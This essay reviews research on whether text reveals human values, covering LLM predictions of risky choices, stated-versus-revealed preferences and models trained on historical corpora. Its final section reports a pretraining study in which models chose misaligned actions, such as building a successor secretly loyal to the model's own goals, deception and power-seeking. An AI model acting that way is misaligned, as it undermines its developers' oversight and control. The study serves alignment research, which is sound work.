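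This mildly supports the claim that text contains human values, because it suggests that comparisons with surveys may understate how much ordinary writing reveals about conduct. But the behaviour was also self-reported. Someone who likes to write about family will probably mention it when describing both their values and their behaviour, whether or not they spend much time with their family.

### Predicting choices between gambles

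Gambles allow a much larger comparison, because psychologists have recorded thousands of real choices between them. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A 60 per cent chance of $10 has an expected value of $6. Somebody who always maximised expected value would choose it over a guaranteed $5, but many people would take the $5.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2025), Liu, Geng and colleagues used 9,831 problems from the public dataset choices13k, each answered by at least 15 people. They described the gambles in each problem to five post-trained models and asked which gamble a participant would choose. The table gives the results when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

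| Model | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

The stronger models came much closer to expected-value theory than the weakest, but the four larger models all matched people to about the same degree. GPT-4o made one prediction per problem, and its reported error implies that it predicted the gamble with the higher expected value about 97 per cent of the time.

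A confident prediction can be reasonable even when people's choices vary. If 60 per cent of people choose the first gamble, the best guess about any one person is always the first gamble. However, Liu and colleagues also asked the models what proportion of people would choose each option, and separately told them to make the choice themselves. Both tests gave similar results, though the predicted proportions followed expected value slightly less closely.

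When the models answered without reasoning first, they followed expected value less closely but still did not predict people well. GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with people's choices was 0.60. The researchers fitted 18 models of decision-making to its answers, and the best fit suggested that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes used the stated probabilities correctly and sometimes ignored them.

When GPT-4o was asked to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational than its predictions about humans, and closer to what humans actually chose. GPT-4o could evidently predict less rational choices, but did not do so when asked about people.

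"Rational" here means only choosing the option with the higher average payoff. Someone who takes a certain $5 over a 60 per cent chance of $10 may dislike risk, and most economists would not call that an error. So the result shows that the models predicted that people would care less about risk than they do, and only some of the difference comes from people's mistakes.

### Reading preferences from choices

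In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues reversed the task and asked what a choice reveals about the person who made it. Someone who picks one candy when they could have had two others probably likes it a lot, but picking it when nothing else is available reveals very little. When the options are electric shocks, choosing one over two is also uninformative, since most people would rather have fewer.

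People in an earlier study had ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. The models compared the choices two at a time, and the researchers turned the results into rankings. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for candies and 0.87 for shocks.

People's ranking for candies almost exactly matched the one inferred by assuming that the chooser was rational (a correlation of 0.98). Their ranking for shocks fit that assumption less closely. GPT-4o's ranking for shocks was closer to people's than to either of the two main rational models, with which it had correlations of 0.68 and 0.74. GPT-4o had therefore learned something about how people interpret one another that these models leave out.

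Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' assumptions are closer to how people expect others to act than to how people actually act. Learning from text could plausibly produce this result, because writers explain conduct by giving reasons for it. A biographer who writes that a man sold his house to pay for his daughter's treatment describes a deliberate choice, though the man may have dithered for months and sold in a panic. The researchers add that editing removes mistakes in reasoning from blog posts, news articles and books.

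The experiments don't fully establish this explanation. Nobody asked people to predict others' choices on the same gambles, so we don't know whether they would have erred as far as GPT-4o did. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich in which people expected others to be closer to risk-neutral than they were themselves. That result is consistent with the explanation, but it doesn't measure the error on these problems. Post-training is another possible cause. A model trained to solve mathematics problems may calculate expected values whenever a prompt contains probabilities and dollar amounts, whatever could be inferred about people from its corpus. Testing base models would help to separate these causes.

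Assuming that people are more rational than they are would also distort what a model infers from accurate records of their behavior. Suppose a man spends $20 a week on lottery tickets. A reader who assumes he judges the odds correctly has to conclude that he enjoys the game more than he minds the loss. A reader who thinks he overestimates tiny chances can conclude instead that he wants to be rich. The two readers infer different values from the same record, a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe in general terms.

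### Whether newer models are more like people

Later studies disagree about whether better models behave more like people, partly because they measure different things.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested twelve models from four companies, mostly the generation that Liu and colleagues used and the one before it. They gave them classic questions from psychology, including this pair:

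- You have received $1,000. Choose between a certain further $500 and a 50 per cent chance of a further $1,000.
- You have received $2,000. Choose between a certain loss of $500 and a 50 per cent chance of losing $1,000.

The final sums are the same in both questions, either a certain $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. But most people take the certain option in the first question and gamble in the second.

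On six questions about preferences like these, the larger and more advanced models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus agreed with the human majority on four, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku on three, and the older Claude 2 on one. On ten questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities from evidence, the larger and more advanced models instead gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the rational answer to all ten, while its predecessor did so for only two.

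The results on preferences seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that stronger models came closer to expected value. Bini and colleagues conjecture that human feedback in post-training makes models' preferences more human-like. Memorisation is a simpler possible explanation, because the preference questions are famous and many textbooks report how people answered them. The choices13k dataset has thousands of problems, so remembered answers would help much less there.

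Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, like Liu and colleagues, found that reasoning pushes models towards expected value. They fitted curves to the choices of Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. With reasoning on, it switched from the certain sum to the gamble almost exactly at the point where their expected values were equal, and it showed little of people's extra sensitivity to losses. But it wasn't consistently rational, because it strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones even when the expected values were equal.

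Models can also outperform people while making decisions differently. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three tasks, with 120 people per task. In one task, players saw ten red and blue boxes, guessed which colour hid a coin, and bet part of their points. People bet cautiously when the boxes split six to four and raised their bets as the odds improved. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini bet about 90 per cent of their points whatever the odds. Both scored higher than people did, but their bets would mislead anyone trying to learn how people feel about risk.

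*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested the most recent models in these comparisons, twelve in all, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models chose between a standard and a premium version of everyday products. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade, and others as a routine replacement. Like people, every model chose the premium version more often when the prompt suggested pleasure. On average, the models chose it more than twice as often with those prompts as with the routine ones.

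According to the theory of human choice that the researchers used, such prompts work by making people care more about quality and less about price. The researchers varied prices and descriptions slightly to test for both changes in the ten models that allowed the measurement. Both appeared in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and prompt type, compared with the 25 per cent expected if each change were equally likely to go in either direction. The models generally responded sensibly to prices and quality, so their answers weren't random. But no new human participants answered the same questions, so the comparison relies on a theory and on earlier findings about people.

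Sun and colleagues also found that neither size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably made models less sensitive to context. This is compatible with the finding that reasoning brings models' choices between gambles closer to expected value, because no similar calculation determines whether a better jar of jam is worth two dollars more. Across these studies, a model's humanlike answer is weak evidence that it has learned why people choose as they do.

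### Models fitted to recorded choices

Training language models on human choices can make them much better at predicting what people choose. In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on such choices, and it then predicted them more accurately than traditional psychological models did. *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) describes this result and notes that the same model predicted people's risky choices poorly before the fine-tuning.

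Binz and colleagues extended the method in 2025 with Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It generally predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than models psychologists designed for particular tasks. Critics object that accurate prediction doesn't show that Centaur makes decisions the way people do, since it may rely on regularities in the experimental records.

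The main difficulty in using Centaur to judge what text contains is that its success could come from pretraining text, from the ten million added choices, or from both.

Zhu and colleagues show how little prose may be necessary. They trained a network of about 10 million parameters on a million sums such as 30 × 0.79 − 261 × 0.83 = −192.93, and on nothing else. They then wrote gambles as sums, took the network's internal numbers for each, and fitted a regression to predict how many people had chosen each gamble. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices in choices13k they could explain this way, and how other methods compared. (They left out problems on which participants had received feedback.)

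| Basis for the prediction | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Small network trained directly on people's choices | 82.7% |
| Internal numbers of the arithmetic model | 70.8% |
| Internal numbers of Llama 3, given a description in words | 66.2% |
| Prospect theory, a standard psychological model | 51.5% |
| Expected value | 31.6% |
| Internal numbers of the arithmetic model before training | 21.0% |
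| Llama 3's own answers | 14.2% |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on a large part of the web, but its internal representations predicted risky choices slightly less accurately than those of a model whose training data contained no sentences. A language model's success at predicting these choices therefore doesn't prove that it learned to predict them from human prose.

The arithmetic model still needed human data, though. The regression learned from people's choices how to use 960 of the model's internal numbers for each problem, which gave it plenty of room to adapt. When the researchers removed the answers from the training sums and randomised the signs, the figure fell only to 61.4 per cent, still above prospect theory. Much of the predictive power may therefore come from fitting a flexible formula to recorded choices. The direct network's result supports this interpretation,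 because it reached 82.7 per cent without pretraining.

The training sums also reflected a few facts about human life. Their probabilities were chosen to match how often English phrases for different probabilities occur, and their amounts of money to match debits from British bank accounts. These facts mattered little for this dataset, since a version trained on evenly spread numbers explained 69.3 per cent.

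A model's own answers can also greatly understate what its internal numbers make available. Llama 3's answers explained 14.2 per cent of the variation, while a regression on its internal numbers explained 66.2 per cent. Some of the difference is knowledge that the model had but didn't use, and some is information that the regression took from people's choices. The two figures alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributes.

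A fairer test of Centaur would train the same network twice on the same choices, once from pretrained weights and once from random weights. Pretraining would probably help with experiments unlike those in the training data, because the model has to understand the instructions, but understanding instructions is different from knowing what people value. Choices between gambles are mostly about risk and money, so even perfect predictions of them would reveal little about loyalty or honesty.

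### When models' own words and choices differ

Some researchers have looked for a gap between stated and revealed preferences in the models themselves. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which value was more important in every pairing of 16 values, such as privacy, care and truthfulness. They then had the models choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas from the AIRiskDilemmas set, and ranked the values by how often the models chose actions that served them.

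The rank correlation between the values each model stated and the values it favored in its choices was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked directly but first in their choices. With only 16 values, correlations of this size are compatible with no relationship, so the results don't show that the models systematically choose the opposite of what they profess. The ranking based on choices also depends on another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the dilemmas and decided which values each action served.

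In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) report similar inconsistencies and suggest that we should expect them in models trained on the writing of inconsistent people. Some of their comparisons are loose. In one, they asked the model whether people generally put looks before money when choosing a partner, then told it that it was Peter and had it choose between Veronica and Flora. A model could answer these questions differently without being inconsistent, because the first is about people in general and the second is about one person.

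These gaps between models' direct answers and their choices are poor evidence of what text reveals about people. The dilemmas in AIRiskDilemmas put the model in the role of an AI system, often one deciding whether to report another AI, and few people have written about being in that position. Post-training may also have shaped the answers and the choices differently. To show that a model's inconsistency comes from human writing, researchers would need to find the same inconsistency in base models and in people who answered the same questions.

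### Records of conduct, and what choices leave out

Text records more of what people say than of what they do, but court records, diaries, reviews and gossip still describe a great deal of conduct, subject to reporting bias. A product review often covers both a choice and the buyer's later judgement of it. Psychologists also publish their experiments, including those showing that people don't maximise expected value. GPT-4o's training data almost certainly included those findings, but the model still predicted that people would choose the option with the higher expected value. In this case, the error came more from the model's failure to apply the information than from a lack of it in the text.

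Even a complete record of what people do would be an unreliable guide to what they value. In the pair of questions about $1,000 and $2,000, someone who takes the certain sum in one and gambles in the other makes opposite choices between identical outcomes. No single ranking of those outcomes fits both choices, so at least one choice reflects the wording of the question.

Addiction raises a similar difficulty. A smoker who buys cigarettes every morning and pays for a course to help her stop has revealed two conflicting preferences, and counting purchases would give the cigarettes far more weight. Her stated wish to quit is probably a better guide to her values than her purchases are, although the purchases better predict what she will do tomorrow.

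People's choices also depend on their options. A man who takes a dangerous mining job shows only that he prefers it to his alternatives, which may have been worse. If he writes to a newspaper to complain about the ventilation, his letter shows that he wants it improved, which his decision to keep working there does not. Stated preferences can therefore correct what we infer from choices, although conduct can also reveal that people have exaggerated in describing themselves.

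For these reasons, a model that expects people to be more sensible than they are is not always a worse assistant. Liu and colleagues propose training separate models to match people's expectations and to match their behaviour. A government estimating how many workers will join a pension scheme needs a model that predicts their inertia, but a worker who asks for help with her savings would probably prefer advice that doesn't reproduce it.

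## Models trained on deliberately different text

Most of the models that have been compared with surveys and records of behaviour were trained on much the same recent web text, so the comparisons can't show how the models would have answered if trained on different text. The most direct way to find out is to change the pretraining corpus and train again. If only the corpus changes and the model's moral answers change too, the text must be responsible.

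*Lüshi-1840* (Liu 2026) comes close to this ideal with small models of classical Chinese. One was trained on books written before 1840, and another on the same text plus 34.3 million characters of later court records and books, an increase of 2.7 per cent. Liu tested how well each predicted historical annals that were in neither training set. They did about equally well on events up to the 1810s. From the 1820s, where the added records begin, the model without them needed 7 to 20 per cent more bits to encode the annals. The addition improved prediction only for the decades it covered. This tested knowledge of events, but the same design would work for values.

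Comparisons of values across eras are usually much less clean, because several other things change with the text:

- **Size.** Less old text survives, so models trained on it tend to be smaller and less capable.
- **Style.** Luo and colleagues rewrote a test about everyday situations in the prose of the 1800s. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 per cent, while that of their own model of old books rose from 36.2 to 40.0.
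- **Text quality.** Software has to read old print from scans. In Kocur (2026), *Wieszcz-XIX*, which describes models of old Polish, nine of 20 sampled passages were too jumbled to reconstruct.
- **Post-training.** Modern examples or ratings can bring modern attitudes back in.

### Keeping later text out

Luo and colleagues' model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters. Its corpus contains 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, about 98 per cent of it from books in Harvard's library. Talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in 2026, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, including newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law.

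Both are historically bounded models, meaning their developers trained them from scratch only on text from before a set date. Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1913 is much easier, but it doesn't reliably remove the model's information about later events.

Filtering by date does not keep out all later text. Scanned books carry modern library stamps and catalogue notes, which Luo and colleagues removed. Libraries also often date a journal by the year it began. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* began in 1789, so later volumes got through the filter, and an early version of TypewriterLM could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Talkie's developers avoided the newest text-recognition software because it can insert present-day facts into an old page. Even so, Talkie can correctly say who was US president in 1936.

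Post-training can also introduce modern text. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM's example answers from the words of passages written before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the". They warn that post-training with feedback from modern AI models introduces modern language and behaviour, and cite Talkie as an example of this kind of post-training.

They then asked each model about more than a thousand events that happened after its cutoff. Neither model gave both the right year and another correct detail for more than 0.1 per cent of them. That is reassuring, but the models didn't know much about earlier events either. Talkie gave both for 34.5 per cent of the events before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM for at most 6.2 per cent.

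Leaked values are harder to detect than leaked facts. If a model can describe the Civil Rights Act, its training data must include later text, but answers that favor racial equality could come from abolitionist writing. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that social values from after 1913 could have entered their model unnoticed. They didn't test how it answers moral questions, so the evidence on such answers comes mainly from Talkie.

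### Old survey questions as unfinished sentences

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared Talkie's moral judgements with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It started from questions put to Americans in Gallup polls first run between the 1930s and 1960s, and in the General Social Survey, which has repeated many of its questions since 1972.

A model that only continues text may not answer a question, so the researchers rewrote each question as an unfinished sentence. In 1936, Gallup asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. The rewritten version describes the same situation but stops after the word "is", and the model adds a one-word judgement and then a reason.

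The researchers chose 12 sentences, eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey, on topics such as contraception, euthanasia, same-sex relations and women in high political office. They excluded factual questions, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, and removed words like "wrong" from the sentences so that any verdict had to come from the model. They sampled 25 completions of each sentence from each model and generally took the most common side as the model's answer.

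According to Talkie's answers, the death penalty for murder and spanking a misbehaving child are justifiable, and interracial marriages are unsuccessful because racial differences prevent harmony. Talkie's answers were opposed to GPT-5.5's on 10 of the 12 topics.

Ten out of 12 probably overstates how far the two corpora differ in general. When choosing General Social Survey questions, the researchers favoured those on which opinion had changed most since the questions were first asked. They point out that their 12 topics are a sample of contested positions, not of morality as a whole. A set that included theft, cruelty to children and ingratitude would almost certainly have produced more agreement.

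In 94 of 300 initial attempts, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side, so the researchers made it choose between two options. Talkie's answers were divided on euthanasia and spanking.

It is also unclear how much of Talkie's behaviour comes from post-training, because the paper describes the version it used as instruction-tuned in one place and not instruction-tuned in another. But modern feedback would probably have pushed Talkie towards modern views, so it is unlikely to explain why Talkie disagreed with GPT-5.5 so often.

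The researchers compared Talkie's verdicts with the oldest available Gallup results. Most respondents agreed with Talkie on five of the eight topics, or five of seven if abortion is excluded because the poll asked about a specific case. Tossing a coin for each topic would match at least five of eight about 36 per cent of the time, so this is hardly any evidence that Talkie reflects public opinion. It isn't good evidence against it either, because the polls were taken after Talkie's cutoff, some more than 30 years later, and opinion could have changed by then.

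In the paper's main experiment, which had 240 present-day participants, talking to Talkie changed what participants believed about the past. This result provides no evidence about what people valued in 1930.

### Prejudices in Polish and Chinese models

Kocur trained three models on about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, mostly from periodicals. When a prompt mentioned the period's debate about Jews in Galicia, the two larger models both produced antisemitic text. One reproduced a hostile stock character from the press of the time. The other imitated a population report, with invented numbers that contradicted each other.

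Because that prompt was very likely to elicit such material, Kocur also tried 2,577 neutral ones. The largest model mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group in 12.4 per cent of its continuations. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three prejudiced. If the rest are similar, about 1 per cent of all continuations from neutral prompts are prejudiced, but the sample is so small that the true rate could easily be two or three times higher or lower.

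Liu reports that the largest classical Chinese model (983 million parameters) also reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. Liu did not measure how often this happens.

The models learned these attitudes without labels. Pretraining on a society's writings can evidently transmit values that the writers took for granted, as well as those they argued for. This supports the claim that text carries information about values, but those values are not necessarily good.

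It is much harder to infer how common such prejudices were. How often a model expresses hostility depends on what newspapers chose to print. A newspaper might mention a minority mostly when there was a dispute, and readers who got on well with their neighbours had little reason to write in.

### Whether models can speak for a particular group

People in 1930 disagreed with one another about as much as people do now, so the phrase "the values of 1930" is misleading. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether models can take the position of a specific kind of writer. Its 866 questions are based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930, and each includes a description of the kind of writer the model should answer as.

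One question is how an Indian physician and nationalist historian would have described, in 1922, the British politician Thomas Macaulay's importance in bringing Western education to India. The right answer is a passage in which the historian says that Indians had introduced it themselves before Macaulay intervened. One wrong answer, from an 1882 colonial government report, credits Macaulay. Both passages are authentic, so a model that had learned only a general "period view" couldn't tell which one to give.

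The first of two tests checked whether a model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Talkie could be compared unusually fairly with a model of the same design and training budget that was trained on modern web text. On questions that call for a short passage suited to a social context, Talkie gave the highest probability to the authentic answer 24.9 per cent of the time, and the modern model did so 13.6 per cent of the time. Each question had three to seven wrong answers, so guessing would score roughly 12 to 25 per cent.

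The old text clearly made a difference, but the difference may have little to do with values. Underwood and colleagues note that style can determine the probability of answers this long. A model trained on modern prose may assign the authentic passage a low probability because of its wording, even if it represents the writer's opinions accurately.

In the second test, models wrote their own answers and another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared them with authentic passages and with wrong answers. The researchers set the scale so that authentic passages score 90 on average. These are some of the scores on the same kind of question:

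| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Talkie, post-trained | 32.9 |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.4, given the wrong description of the writer | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 |

The best results came from large modern models, although their training text includes a century of later opinion. Talkie's low score doesn't prove that its corpus lacked the information, because the model also had trouble following complicated instructions. A difference of ten points means that human readers would prefer the higher-scoring model's answer only about 55 per cent of the time.

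GPT-5.4 lost almost 14 points when given the wrong description, so it did use the description. But it kept most of its score, which suggests that a good deal of the score depends on general competence and period style. A high score is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a model knows what a particular group, such as Quakers in the 1860s, believed.

The modern models also tended to caricature the past by exaggerating whatever differs most from today's norms. For instance, they made female characters too pious. Similarly, the post-trained model asked to answer as a Russian greatly overstated Russians' disapproval of sex outside marriage. Training on later writing about the Victorians may help a model imitate them, but it also exposes the model to stereotypes about them.

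### Whose values survive in print

Models trained on old text may differ from models trained on new text because old text faithfully conveys the values of its time, or because it conveys only the values of the people who published. Talkie would disagree with GPT-5.5 about married women's work in either case, so disagreement between models can't show which explanation is right.

Suppose that one adult in ten in a country publishes anything, and that 70 per cent of these writers approve of a law. Support among all adults could then be anywhere from 7 per cent, if no other adults approve, to 97 per cent, if they all do. Learning the writers' views perfectly would not let a model narrow this range, nor would training it on more books by the same kind of writer.

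In all of these corpora, the people who wrote the text differed from the rest of the population. Yakura and colleagues point out that people had unequal chances to write, publish and have their work preserved, and that surviving text over-represents literate people with ties to institutions. Libraries then chose what to keep and scan. One digital library in Kraków supplied nearly 79 per cent of Kocur's text. Liu's corpus leans towards official histories, commentaries on the classics, and Buddhist and Daoist scripture. Liu also excluded 825 books that could not be dated, which removed more of the poorly documented genres.

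Defenders of the first interpretation can reply that print contains information about more people than its authors. Publishers had to sell newspapers and novels, so they had some reason to print what readers would accept. Writers also described people who published nothing, and some sources preserve those people's own words. The Old Bailey corpus, for example, records speech from London's central criminal court. These records could narrow the range between 7 and 97 per cent a good deal.

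That reply is reasonable, but such sources make up very little of the text. The Old Bailey supplies 0.07 per cent of TypewriterLM's corpus. Witnesses in criminal trials were also speaking to a judge, and the thoughts of a servant in a novel are what the novelist imagines servants think. The argument from readers' purchases is stronger for newspapers than for the learned books that fill a university library, and it doesn't apply to people who couldn't read.

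The information that text carries about values, I(V;T), depends on whose values V stands for. It is probably large for the social classes whose writing was published in 1900. It is smaller by an unknown amount for the whole population, and it may be very small for groups who appear only in other people's writing.

Opinion polls could help measure the difference, but US polls hardly overlap in time with the available historical models. Gallup's questions begin in 1935, while large collections of freely usable English text become scarce after 1930, mainly because of copyright. The Ranke-4B models, however, have training cutoffs ranging from 1913 to 1946. Comparing the 1946 model with polls from the preceding decade would be a much better test than comparing Talkie with polls taken after its cutoff. It would still provide little evidence about earlier periods, when nobody polled the public and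 fewer people could write.

Modern web text has a milder form of the same bias. Far more people can publish now that it is cheap, but many still don't, and models poorly matched the views of older people and frequent worshippers.

### What a corpus of many eras says about moral change

A corpus that covers several centuries, as modern ones do to some extent, could contain information that text from any single period lacks. It records what people valued at different times, and often the arguments that changed their minds. This matters most for idealised values, because no document reports them directly, but a model might be able to extrapolate them from the record if moral views change in predictable ways.

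In free conversation, Yakura and colleagues' participants often pointed out that Talkie endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups in ways that contradicted it. If that tension comes from the text, then writers before 1930 already accepted principles that count against some of their own verdicts, and part of the later change could have come from applying those principles more consistently. This is only an informal observation about one model, and small models contradict themselves for many reasons.

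A modern model can't show whether the change in opinion on interracial marriage was predictable, because its corpus contains the outcome. Historically bounded models avoid this problem. Researchers could train a series of them with cutoffs from 1900 to 2000, as Yakura and colleagues suggest, and ask each model which practices of its time people will come to regard as wrong. If the early models predicted the later models' moral judgments better than chance, that would be evidence that text contains information about the direction of moral change.

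Soares's proposed test of a model trained only on text from before 1990 follows the same logic, but today's historical models are too weak for a failure to be strong evidence. A model that can recall only a third of the events from before its training cutoff does not fairly represent the moral ideas that people of its era could imagine.

Even successful prediction of how people's values changed would not show that reflection caused the change, since values also change for many other reasons, including wars, new technology and propaganda. Yakura and colleagues suggest taking a model trained on text up to 1930 and continuing its training up to 1950 in two versions, one with text about the Second World War and one without. If both versions came to produce text that approves of married women working, the argument that the war caused this change in values would look weaker. But almost all text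 from those years refers to the war, so somebody would have to construct the corpus without it, and there would be no historical record to check the resulting model against.

There is also only one human history to learn from, and many of its moral changes happened together. A trend in what people wrote doesn't show that they would endorse it after reflection, or that it was an improvement. A society whose members gradually persuaded each other to accept cruelty would also leave a record of arguments and changed minds.

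### Adding documents to a modern corpus

Researchers can also keep a modern corpus and change a small part of it, which avoids most of the differences in size, style and quality. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues had already incorporated human preferences directly into pretraining in 2023.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether what people write about AI affects how a model behaves when told that it is an AI assistant. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens:

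- One learned from an ordinary corpus, mostly web text.
- One learned from the same corpus after a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the main pretraining data.
- One learned from the ordinary corpus plus about 5.5 billion tokens of machine-written documents in which AI systems behave badly.
- One learned from the ordinary corpus plus about the same amount of text in which AI systems behave well and the documents explain why.

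The additions made up about 1 per cent of the training text and included news articles, research papers and science fiction. Tice and colleagues gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions, such as designing a successor loyal to its developers' goals or one secretly loyal to the model's own. One set of questions covered situations that also appeared in the added documents. Another set, drawn from textbooks, had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

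| Pretraining text | Situations in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. Bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over.

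The effect also persisted after post-training. All four models were trained in the same way on millions of example conversations and then on preferred answers. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on text with good examples chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. However, the post-training data mostly covered refusing dangerous or abusive requests, not deception or seeking power. Post-training aimed at the behaviour being tested might have closed more of the gap.

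The model trained on text about bad AI behaviour was better than the ordinary model after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that many examples of bad conduct in the training text may make such conduct easier for later training to identify and suppress. If so, a corpus without bad examples isn't necessarily the best for learning good values.

The ordinary model's 45 per cent is close to the 50 per cent that random choice would give, so it does not prove that ordinary text teaches models to misbehave. Removing AI discussion from the training text lowered the figure to 31 per cent, which suggests that existing writing about AI makes models behave worse and that text about other subjects supplies useful norms. A model trained on little text about AI but a great deal about employees, doctors and promises may infer that an assistant should not deceive the people it works for.

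The added documents contained much less new information than their length implies. Each of 2,671 situations had an average of about 2,800 good documents, all favouring the same one of two actions. Specifying all those choices takes at most 2,671 bits, and "the AI does what its developers intended" covers nearly all of them. The documents also gave reasons, which add some information, but most were probably familiar from writing about human conduct. Repetition seems to have changed what kind of character the model associated with an AI more than it changed what the model knew about right and wrong. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on 80 answers had probably worked in a similar way.

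Modern language models wrote the added documents, so the documents also reflect the values of those models' developers. The experiment therefore can't show that ordinary human text would produce such good answers by itself. Choosing the better of two described actions also doesn't show that a model would act that way without being given the options.

For most human roles, such as a nurse or a landlord, an ordinary corpus contains centuries of description, praise and complaint, so adding 1 per cent more text would probably change less than it would for AI assistants. AI assistants are too recent for people to have written much about them from experience, and a good part of what was written before they existed was fiction about machines that turn on their makers. Text is likely to be least reliable as a guide to conduct in roles like this one, where most of it was written before anyone had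 experience of the role.
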